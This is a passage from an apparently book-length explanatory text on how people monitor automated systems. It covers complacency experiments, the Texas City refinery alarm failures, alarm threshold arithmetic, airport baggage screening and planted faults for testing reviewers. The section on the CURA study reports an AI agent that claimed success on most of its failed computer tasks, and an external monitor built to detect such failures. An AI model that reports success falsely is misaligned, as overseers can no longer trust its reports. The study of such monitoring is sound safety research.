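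The calculation also assumes that operators know how often the system fails, but those who have seen only a few failures, or who missed some, can't estimate that rate well. Skitka's students thought their aid missed far more events than it did, so by this calculation they should have checked more often than necessary. They still missed two in five of the events the aid failed to announce. Expecting few failures can't explain these misses, although students who cared mainly about the tracking task might have chosen to accept them.

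### Is complacency an explanation?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected more broadly in 2004 that "complacency" merely replaces one label with another and is so loosely defined that no evidence could count against it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots, for example, defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". If an investigator already knows that an officer failed to check a receiver, calling the officer complacent assigns blame without explaining why the officer didn't check it.

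Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending these concepts, including trust in automation and situation awareness. They argued that researchers can measure such states separately from performance and use them to make falsifiable predictions.

Some evidence linking complacency to missed automation failures is weaker than it looks, because the questionnaire used to measure potential for complacency may simply identify people who are less attentive in general. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes a 2001 study in which Prinzel and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 40 students. High scorers were worse at noticing failures of an automated system, as the theory predicts, but they were also worse at the manual tracking task. If they had neglected the automation to concentrate on tracking, they should have tracked better. Scores also correlated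 strongly (0.71) with reports of everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs.

The controlled comparisons are a stronger reply to Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism. The same gauges were easy to monitor alone but hard to monitor alongside other tasks, and students missed far more of the same six events when they had an aid. These differences need an explanation whatever researchers call them, and competition for attention explains much of the pattern, but not all of it. Skitka's aid gave students less to watch, but they did not track any better, so the attention it freed did not visibly go to their main task. The criticism applies more strongly to accident reports, where there is no comparison group and investigators often infer complacency from the accident.

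### Training with real failures

Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring how much people check while the automation is still right. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in 2008 with 24 people running a simulated process plant. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and participants could open readings to verify its advice. The researchers recorded how much of this information each person looked at. Participants checked too little, and those who followed a false diagnosis were among those who checked least, though low checking did not always lead to an error.

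Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked significantly more in the test than the others did, though still not always enough. A warning alone appears to be less effective, since people in the earlier gauge and prompt experiments also knew that their automation could fail.

Training on one kind of failure may not protect against another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey again used 24 participants, but this time the system sometimes failed to raise an alarm during training. People who had experienced these misses monitored the alarm function more closely and made fewer omission errors than those who had only been told that failures might occur. However, they did not check the system's diagnoses any more carefully and were just as likely to follow a wrong one.

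Teaching people about these errors can also make them less likely to follow wrong instructions. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Some received the usual training, some were told that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and some were also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The last group followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after the usual training, but missed just as many events the aid didn't announce. Telling people only that they must verify made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each prompt.

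Adding a second person did not help either. The co-pilots in this experiment shared responsibility for monitoring, but they too had another task, a sheet of multiplication problems. The training reduced only commission errors, perhaps because people told to verify can do so when a prompt appears, but have no such cue when the aid fails to announce an event.

Seeing automation fail can also change people's behaviour less than one might expect. In Victor Riley's 1996 experiments, which Gawron also describes, students could choose whether to let an automatic system do a sorting task. The number who used it did not fall after it had failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. However, in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that failures affected people more than trouble-free operation did.

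The Royal Majesty's officers had learned from experience to expect the map to jump when the GPS failed, but this did not help them when the cable broke. Trainers who plant faults face the same difficulty, because they have to choose which failures people practise on, and the next real one may look different.

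## Alarms at the Texas City refinery and in the laboratory

Engineers often add an alarm where they expect people to stop watching a reading, because an alarm can monitor it continuously. This raises Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm itself fails. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower. One alarm stayed on for ten hours, and two others failed to sound. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

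### A falling reading in a filling tower

The crew was restarting the 170-foot (52-metre) tower after a month of maintenance. The tower separated raffinate, a flammable liquid used in petrol, into lighter and heavier parts. Normally, liquid filled only the bottom few feet. A level transmitter there measured a five-foot span whose top was about nine feet above the base, and operators in the control room saw the level as a percentage of that span.

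During the night shift, an operator filled the tower until the reading reached 99 percent. The written procedure called for 50 percent, but operators usually went well above it because the level tended to drop during a startup, and losing the flow from the bottom would shut down the furnace. The tower held 13 feet of liquid, about four feet more than the transmitter could measure. The operator then stopped the pumps and left early, without recording which steps he had completed.

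The day shift resumed pumping at 9:51 a.m. The board operator, who ran the unit from a control room, kept the outlet valve shut because he thought he had been told not to send heavy raffinate to storage. The colleague who gave the instruction believed he was talking about light raffinate. For the next three hours, liquid went in and little or none came out, while the level reading fell from 97 percent.

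| Time | Reading | Height implied by the reading | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The reading fell because the liquid became less dense as the furnace heated the tower. The transmitter was a displacer type, as Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues (2020) note in *Texas City Refinery explosion*, so it measured how strongly the liquid pushed up on a submerged weight. That push grows as the liquid covers more of the weight, but once the weight is fully covered, it depends only on the liquid's density. The transmitter was also calibrated incorrectly for this liquid, so it read less than 100 percent even when completely submerged.

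The level reading fell slowly, which the board operator expected because he had seen the level drop in earlier startups as the tower warmed up. A frozen reading might have made him suspicious.

### Which alarms sounded

The tower had two high-level alarms. The first used the transmitter's reading and sounded at 3:09 a.m., when that reading passed 72 percent. The night shift acknowledged it, and it stayed on until the explosion. Operators expected this alarm because they deliberately filled the tower past that point during startups. The alarm would have been on whether the tower held 8 feet of liquid or 158 feet.

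The second alarm had its own switch and wiring, so it could have provided independent evidence of the level. It should have sounded at 7.9 feet, a reading of about 78 percent, but its worn and misaligned parts had jammed. The board operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped.

The transmitter read 97 percent, a level at which a working alarm would already have been on, but the alarm was silent. To notice this mismatch, the operator needed to know the level at which the alarm was set, and BP had not put that figure in the procedure, the control data or the training materials.

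A third alarm was on the blowdown drum, a vessel that received whatever escaped through the tower's relief valves. The alarm had a damaged float and did not sound as the drum filled. When the pressure in the tower spiked at 1:14 p.m., the board operator announced over the radio that the drum alarm had not sounded, and the crew again blamed the pressure on trapped gas or a lack of returning liquid. Technicians usually tested this alarm by pushing the float with a rod, which showed that the switch worked but did not reveal the damage to the float.

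Operators also had a sight glass for checking the level by eye, but it had been too dirty to read for several years. They had reported both the sight glass and the transmitter before the startup, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair the transmitter. The day before the explosion, a supervisor stopped technicians who were checking the critical alarms, then initialled the form to say the checks were complete.

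### Flow in against flow out

The flow meters still provided good evidence that the level reading was wrong. Liquid was entering at 20,000 barrels a day, or about 35,000 gallons an hour. The tower held about 154,800 gallons when full, or roughly 910 gallons per foot of height, so with the outlet shut the level should have risen by about 38 feet an hour.

The outflow meter was also faulty, showing about 4,100 barrels a day leaving through the closed valve. Even if the operator had believed it, the difference between inflow and outflow would have implied that the liquid was rising about 30 feet an hour. Some mismatch was normal while liquid filled the pipes and other equipment, but not one this large for three hours.

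The control system showed the two flows on different screens and did not calculate the difference. The board operator was also running two other process units. BP had estimated that the three units needed 10.5 hours of work in a 12-hour shift when all were running normally, and a startup adds more. The only supervisor on shift with experience of the unit had left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him. The operators had been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

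At 12:41 p.m. the pressure rose because the liquid was squeezing the nitrogen left in the tower. The crew blamed overheating, which had caused high pressure in earlier startups. At about the same time, the board operator became concerned that no heavy raffinate was leaving, and he began to open the outlet valve. He had noticed the right discrepancy, but he did not know that the tower was nearly full. The hot liquid flowing out passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The tower's contents expanded and spilled over the top at 1:14 p.m.

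The operators learned of the overflow from a radio message that liquid was coming out of the blowdown drum. They began shutting off fuel to the furnace about 15 seconds later, but the vapour ignited at 1:20 p.m., most likely at an idling truck. The transmitter had been giving a false reading for more than eight hours.

A similar accident had happened in 1994 at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Operators pumped liquid into a tower for hours while its outlet was shut and several instruments gave wrong readings. British investigators recommended displays that compare what enters a unit with what leaves it, and a device that stops the feed automatically. The Texas City tower had neither. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board pointed out that, even if every level instrument had worked, an operator would still have had to respond correctly and in time to prevent an overflow.

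### Choosing when an alarm should sound

Alarms are dangerous when they fail to sound, but they can also sound too readily to be useful, as the 72 percent alarm did. Like an operator, an alarm has a threshold, or criterion, which its designer chooses.

Suppose an AI system carries out 10,000 tasks and 10 of them fail silently. The table compares two possible settings for an alarm.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
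|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Failures flagged, of 10 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Sound tasks flagged, of 9,990 | about 500 | about 50 |
| Positive predictive value | about 2% | about 14% |
| Failures missed | 0.5 | 2 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that turn out to be real failures. If p is the base rate of failure, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

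PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

At the low threshold, the probability that an alarm signals a real failure is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.04995), or 1.9 percent. The alarm catches 95 percent of failures and wrongly flags only 5 percent of sound tasks, yet about 98 of every 100 alarms are false. Sound tasks outnumber failures by 999 to 1, so even 5 percent of them is far more than the total number of failures.

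How often an alarm is right depends as much on the base rate of failure as on the alarm itself. If one task in ten failed, the same low-threshold alarm would be right 68 percent of the time. Making a system more reliable therefore makes an unchanged alarm less believable. At the original base rate, an alarm with an 80 percent hit rate could flag only 8 of the 9,990 sound tasks if half of its warnings were to be real.

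The two settings are almost equally good at telling failures from sound tasks (d′ is 3.3 for one and 3.4 for the other), so the choice depends mainly on how the harm from missed failures compares with the work of checking false alarms. The low threshold catches 1.5 more failures on average but raises about 450 more false alarms, or about 300 extra checks for each additional failure found. The extra checks may be worthwhile if a missed failure could cause an explosion, but not if it means a badly formatted spreadsheet. The calculation assumes that the operator checks the 500th alarm as carefully as the first.

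### What false alarms and misses do to operators

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, which he wrote with Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert sounds and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. The Texas City operators did not comply with the 72 percent alarm, but they relied on the silence of the other two.

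In principle, frequent false alarms give operators reason to doubt an alarm when it sounds, but not to doubt its silence. If the alarm often misses failures instead, operators have reason to keep checking while it is silent, but can still trust it when it sounds.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this prediction in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that they published as a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to work out the gauge's value and decide whether it was outside a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. The value went out of range in half of the trials.

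One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. A fourth group's alarm sounded only during failures but missed 32 of the 40. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
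| Average time to respond to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time to respond after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

False alarms did more harm than missed failures. People whose aid was prone to false alarms were slower and less accurate than people with no aid. They agreed with 93 percent of its correct alarms, but took four times as long as the group with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also wrongly accepted 35 percent of the false alarms. The group whose aid missed most failures did about as well as the group with no aid, and overlooked only 5 percent of the failures that the aid missed.

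False alarms also reduced reliance, which the simple theory does not predict. The false-alarm group tracked the target worse than the perfect-alarm group even before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they were looking at the gauge unnecessarily. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the alarms themselves may have been distracting, or that participants may have checked the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm. They add that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may have concluded that the whole system was unreliable.

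The miss-prone group's success is less reassuring about whether operators would notice silent failures. Those participants knew that their alarm missed most failures, and a failure occurred in every second trial, so they had good reason to keep watching. An operator whose alarm misses two failures a year gets little practice at finding them and may never learn that it missed any.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested student pilots in a simulation, varying how readily a traffic alert sounded and how many levels of warning it had. More false alerts made the pilots less compliant, but they did better on their other task, probably because an alert that sounds readily rarely misses anything, so they could leave the traffic display alone while the alert was quiet.

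Alerts with several levels are called likelihood alarms, because the level depends on how probable a failure is. In the earlier example, a designer could use both thresholds at once. The 58 tasks above the high threshold would trigger an urgent alarm, which would be right about 14 percent of the time. Another 451 would trigger a mild caution, which would be right about once in 300. The operator could check every urgent alarm and look at the cautions when time allowed. The alarm would be no better at telling failures from sound tasks, but unlike a single alarm, it would show the operator which alerts were more likely to be real failures.

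### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

False alarms are common in air traffic control, apparently without doing this much harm. A computer alerts the controller when radar data suggest that two aircraft will pass too close together. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 percent of these conflict alerts were a nuisance at US centres that handle cruising aircraft, and 44 percent at facilities nearer airports.

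In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records surrounding 495 conflict alerts. They counted an average of 45 percent as false, with a range of 28 to 58 percent. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the ignored alerts were real or that those controllers were slower to respond. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. The researchers concluded that the alert system needed no major change.

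The false-alarm-prone aid in the laboratory was wrong in 44 percent of its alarms, almost the same share as in the controllers' system, so the rate of false alarms can't explain why the students suffered and the controllers apparently did not. The most plausible explanation is that controllers already know about the traffic, because watching the aircraft on radar is their main task. They can quickly judge whether an alert is real, and many alerts concern conflicts they have already dealt with. To check an alarm, the students had to stop tracking and work out the value of an awkward gauge. When the converging paths were hard to picture, controllers depended more on the system to warn them and complied less when it did.

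The study compared centres as they were, and they may have differed in ways other than their rate of false alerts. It also included only about 270 real alerts, too few to rule out that controllers occasionally ignore one. Some systems are far less accurate than those in the study. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 alerts from a West African system to be false, so a controller who ignored every alert there would have been right more than 99 percent of the time.

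### Rules for designing alarms

The process industries' main standards for keeping alarms useful are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard with an international counterpart, IEC 62682. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises the targets in both. It uses the third edition of EEMUA 191, which the association has replaced with a fourth, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

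The basic rule is that an alarm should indicate a problem that requires the operator to act. A company should first write an "alarm philosophy" that sets out what alarms are for and who is responsible for them. In the next step, called rationalisation, a team reviews each proposed or existing alarm, decides whether it is needed, gives it a priority and records the reason. The company then measures how the alarms perform.

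| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console | About 1 every 10 minutes |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Less than 1% |
| Alarms left on for a long period, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) |
| Alarms that repeatedly switch on and off | None |
| Share of alarms by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

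An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. The average rate is based on the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond, which the IChemE Safety Centre puts at about ten minutes. At that pace, one operator would need 85 hours to handle the 509 alarms from the low threshold in the earlier example and less than 10 hours to handle the 58 from the high threshold.

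The 72 percent alarm at Texas City broke the basic rule, because operators expected it and did nothing about it. A count of long-standing alarms might still have missed it, because it had been on for only ten hours. Most of these measures also can't reveal a broken alarm. The jammed switch and the damaged float produced no alarms, which would have made the refinery's figures look better. The standards also cover maintenance, but a company that looks only at the alarm rate could mistake a failed alarm for a plant running normally. Someone has to raise the liquid level, or simulate the rise realistically, to see whether the alarm sounds.

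### An alarm for AI agents

Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Supervisors often rely on an agent's own report that it has finished. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable that report is and whether an external alarm could be more reliable.

An agent built on the model qwen3.7-plus attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. It fully solved 290 of them, and its average score of 82.9 was above the human reference of 72.4. Of the 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. Of the other seven failures, six reached the step limit and one was stopped by a content filter. The agent had a command for reporting failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

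A supervisor who read only the final reports would therefore have missed most of the failures. The traces, which record the agent's steps, contained more evidence. Phrases such as "different approach" or "going in circles" appeared in 83 percent of failed runs, compared with 45 percent of successful ones. In one run the agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles", then marked the task as done and scored zero. Length explains part of the difference, because failed runs were 2.4 times as long.

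CURA, the external alarm, reads the trace and the screenshots while the agent works. At each step it calculates a risk score from six signals, including recent phrases of doubt, the amount of text generated, and how far the screen differs from what successful runs would lead it to predict. It then adds the scores up:

W(now) = max(0, W(before) + S − 0.5)

Here S is the risk score for the current step and W is the running total, which can't fall below zero. The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 at the middle setting. If every step scored 1.5, W would rise by 1 per step and the alarm would sound at step 17. A long run of high scores therefore raises W much more than one odd step does.

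The researchers set the threshold using only successful runs, so they did not need known failures. The method gives 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate will stay below a chosen limit if future tasks resemble the ones used to set the threshold. It does not guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch.

| Limit on false alarms | Failures flagged, of 71 | Successful runs flagged, of 290 | Positive predictive value | Median warning before the run ended |
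|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 7 | 74% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 30 | 19 | 61% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 43 | 46 | 48% | 19 steps |

One task in five failed in this test. At the middle setting, the alarm caught 42 percent of failures, and most of its alarms were real. If only 10 tasks in 10,000 failed, the same alarm would catch about 4 of them and raise about 650 false alarms, so its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, would drop to 0.6 percent.

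A much simpler alarm that tracked only how much text the agent produced caught 34 percent of failures under the same 10 percent limit. CURA caught 41 percent when the researchers tested its false alarm rate on runs they had not used to set it. Under the 5 percent limit, the simple alarm did slightly better than CURA. CURA may therefore mostly be detecting that the agent is taking a long time.

A stronger model, claude-opus-5, took the place of a human operator. When the alarm sounded, it could correct the agent or make it plan again. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks at the 20 percent setting. The alarm sounded in 38, and 23 of the 70 tasks now succeeded. The same number succeeded when the stronger model planned all 70 tasks from the start. They also reran the 46 successful tasks that the alarm had flagged, and 8 of them now failed, leaving a net gain of 15 tasks. Some of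 those 8 may have failed by chance, because the agent does not do a task the same way twice, but intervening after a false alarm can clearly have risks as well as costs.

The false alarm rate tripled when the researchers applied the same threshold to an agent with a stronger planning model, so each new system would need its own calibration.

CURA was weakest on the failures that looked most normal. At the middle setting it caught 61 percent of failures in tasks involving several applications, 22 percent in browser tasks, and none in media-player or document tasks. The missed runs were typically short and smooth, so the running total had little time to build up, and they ended in a confident but wrong claim of success. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about the required style. Nothing in the agent's behaviour distinguished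 that run from a good one. Someone could have found the error only by comparing the plan or the finished document with what the task required.

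## Airport baggage screening and planted faults

Airport screeners check X-ray images of passengers' bags for the occasional gun, knife or bomb. Unlike the officers of the Royal Majesty, they have working equipment, and the image shows the threat, though they must recognise it. Their job resembles reviewing the work of a reliable AI system, because almost every case is fine and the rare exception looks much like the rest. Psychologists have measured how often people miss such exceptions. Many airports also plant artificial threats among the real bags, a method that reviewers of AI work could copy.

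### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find targets in simulated baggage images, and varied how many of the images contained one. According to *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013), people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on how often targets appear rather than on how long someone has been watching.

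Professionals show the effect too. In a 2013 study by Wolfe and other colleagues, newly trained US airport security officers missed more threats when threats were rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe published a similar study of specialists who read mammograms that year. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the specialists missed 30 percent of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12 percent of the same cancers when many of the images showed cancer. Trying harder may not help much. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers says people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this behaviour.

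How often each kind of target appears matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. Players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found these 30 items 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may explain part of the gap.

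### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

Much of the prevalence effect comes from a stricter criterion for reporting a target. When targets are rare, people raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets. In a 2010 experiment summarized in Schneier (2010), *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Wolfe and Van Wert put a target in 98 percent of the simulated bags. People then used a looser criterion and raised more false alarms.

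When targets are rare, people also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of the research, reports that they look directly at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that nothing is there. In simple searches, some misses are mistaken key presses. People see the target just after pressing the "absent" key, and they correct themselves if the program lets them. In harder searches, neither letting people correct their answers nor making them search longer prevented the misses.

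Researchers disagree about whether sensitivity falls as well. Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that sensitivity did not change with prevalence in experiments Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007. But it fell along with prevalence in the 2013 test of airport officers and in a study of specialists who examine cell samples for cervical cancer, so a stricter criterion can't be the whole explanation for these professionals.

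Feedback may affect whether people become more or less willing to label doubtful cases as targets when targets grow rare. In 2018 Levari and colleagues found that people became more willing when they classified coloured dots, threatening faces and unethical experiments. Later work suggests that people tend to become less willing if they learn after each case whether they were right, and may become more willing if they don't. People who review AI output often never learn whether the work they approved was sound, so the baggage results may not carry over exactly.

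### Attempts to reduce the effect

In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to help people find rare targets. Adding a second searcher helped little, because the two tended to miss the same targets. Adding more frequent targets helped only if they were of the same kind as the rare one. People found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but a water bottle in 44 percent of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1 percent.

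Short bursts of frequent targets worked better. Participants searched 1,000 images, 2 percent of which contained a target, without feedback. The researchers interspersed ten blocks of 40 images in which half had a target and participants learned whether each answer was right. Participants then missed targets no more often when they were rare than during the bursts. However, they also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from those without stayed about the same. The bursts added 400 images to the search, and Chen and Howe report that the benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

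In the later studies of airport officers and cell-sample specialists, bursts improved sensitivity and shifted the criterion. Chen and Howe hoped for the same result in breast screening. In Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe proposed using one initial reader instead of two and using the time saved to read planted images that always contained a target.

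Volunteers searched noisy images for a letter T in one experiment and for a fuzzy disc meant to resemble a tumour in another. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent, and the volunteers knew why the extra images were there. It made them more willing to report a target, but produced no convincing gain in sensitivity over double reading. In the letter experiment, the average time to decide that an image had no target rose from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds, so the planted images added more time than their number alone would suggest. With only 14 initial readers each, the experiments could have missed a modest gain in sensitivity.

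Too many targets in training can leave people overly suspicious. Madhavan and colleagues trained students on images in which every bag, half the bags or a fifth of the bags held a weapon, then tested them all on images in which a fifth of the bags held an unfamiliar weapon. Students who had seen a weapon in every bag found more of the new weapons, but wrongly flagged 42 percent of harmless bags, compared with 19 percent for students who had seen weapons in half the bags and 2 percent for those who had seen them in a fifth. When the researchers gave every group the same total number of weapons in training, the students trained on weapons in every bag no longer found more of the new ones but still raised more false alarms.

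### Threat image projection

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that airports use to insert a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The system, called threat image projection, typically does this to 1 to 4 percent of bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the inserted image, in case there is also a real threat. If the threat was not artificial, staff search the bag.

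The system records the share of artificial threats that each screener detects. In the European Union, screeners who score below a set minimum must get more training, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. The usual form of projection measures only hits, so a high score may just mean that the screener flags bags readily.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 artificial threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many a screener must see before the score is reliable, meaning that differences in scores reflect real differences between screeners more than chance. About 100 gave a reliability of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, provided the threats were hard enough that screeners missed at least a tenth of them. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences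 for an individual. They found that reliability grew as a standard formula predicts:

new reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Here r is the original reliability and k is the new number of threats the screener sees divided by the original number. If 100 threats give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 threats and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. This airport projected threats onto 2.9 percent of bags, so a screener would have to examine roughly 13,000 bags to see 390 threats.

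The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in nearly 1,200 covert tests, and screeners with higher projection scores were more likely to find them. Earlier evidence was weaker. A 2017 study found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

There is less evidence that projection keeps detection high. Projection raises prevalence and provides feedback, both of which helped in the laboratory. But a prevalence of 2.9 percent is far below the 50 percent in Wolfe's bursts. The covert tests compare screeners who all worked with projection, so they can't show how those screeners would have done without it. The US Government Accountability Office (2016) recommended that the Transportation Security Administration, which runs US airport screening, collect complete data on tests of its X-ray operators and analyse the data nationally.

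### When the planted threats look artificial

If planted threats look different from real ones, screeners can learn to spot the difference instead of the threat. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic 600 X-ray images with planted threats looked. The sample included extra images that screeners had missed. After correcting for this, the researchers classed 34 percent of images as unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in places no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

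The problem was mostly with loose items in trays, where 65 percent of the images were unrealistic, compared with 8 percent for threats inside bags. Screeners at this airport detected 88 percent of projected threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think this figure overstates how many real threats they would find, because unrealistic threats are generally easier to see. Placing more threats inside bags would help, but removing them from trays altogether would not, since screeners might then pay less attention to trays.

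### Planting errors in AI work

An organisation could do something similar with AI by adding outputs with known errors to a reviewer's work, then telling the reviewer afterwards which ones they were. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the first part of this idea, planting errors to measure whether students writing code would catch them. Their tool, Clover, suggested one line of code at a time, which students could accept by pressing the Tab key. Occasionally the suggestion was a planted error, such as a line that made a counter go down when it should go up. The 55 students in the analysis had an hour to solve a programming problem and did not know about the planted lines. Each planted line served as a check, which students failed if they accepted the line without immediately changing it.

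Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab tended to fail more checks (correlation 0.73). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because anyone who accepts every suggestion also accepts the planted lines. Comparing how often each student accepted planted lines and sound ones would better show whether they could tell the two apart. Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to fail fewer checks (correlation −0.26).

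Failed checks were only weakly related to how well the finished program worked (−0.17). One possible reason is that students could run their code against a set of tests, and did so about 15 times on average. The tests provided independent evidence, so a student who accepted a bad line could still discover the mistake a few minutes later. A planted error can therefore measure attention at one moment without measuring whether an error would remain in the finished program. The study did not test whether the checks made students more careful, though Hutchison and colleagues suggest using the checks to give feedback.

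Planted errors in AI work could also have telltale signs. If someone changes a figure in an agent's finished report but not in its trace, a reviewer could catch the error by comparing the two. If the agent had really misread the figure, the wrong number would appear in both. Errors taken from the system's own past failures, with their original traces, would be more realistic. Unlike an artificial gun in an X-ray image, a deliberate mistake in a payment or a prescription could hurt someone, so the organisation also has to remove any planted error that the reviewer misses.

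### How many planted faults are enough?

A reviewer whose true detection rate is p has a probability of pⁿ of catching all n planted faults. A reviewer who detects 80 percent of faults would catch 13 out of 13 about 5.5 percent of the time and 14 out of 14 about 4.4 percent of the time. Fourteen is the smallest number of faults for which a perfect score shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the reviewer detects more than 80 percent. In general, the number of faults needed to show a detection rate above p at that confidence is ln(0.05) / ln(p), rounded up.

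| Detection rate to exceed | Planted faults needed if the reviewer catches all | Planted faults needed if the reviewer misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The organisation has to set the number of planted faults in advance, or it could keep testing until the result looked good. A good reviewer can also fall short through bad luck, since someone who detects 90 percent of faults has only a 23 percent chance of catching all 14.

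These numbers are small, but reviewers may need a long time to reach them. If 2 percent of outputs contain a planted fault, 29 faults require 1,450 reviews, or about seven weeks for someone who checks 40 outputs a day. Pooling results from several reviewers is quicker, but the pooled result describes the team and could hide one person who misses many faults.

The calculation also assumes that planted faults are as hard to detect as real ones. Suppose a reviewer catches every wrong figure but only 40 percent of cases in which the AI has left out an important fact. If real failures are split evenly between the two types, the reviewer detects 70 percent of them. But if all 29 planted faults are wrong figures, the reviewer will catch every one, and the test will appear to show a detection rate above 90 percent. Planting 299 wrong figures would raise the apparent rate to more than 99 percent,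 but the reviewer would still detect only 70 percent of real failures.

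## Doctors and teachers checking wrong AI judgements

A doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis can listen to the patient's heart, and a teacher who checks an AI's grade can read the pupil's answers. Both have evidence that is independent of the AI. In several recent experiments, researchers gave professionals this kind of evidence along with deliberately wrong AI judgements.

### A heart-sound AI that gradually failed

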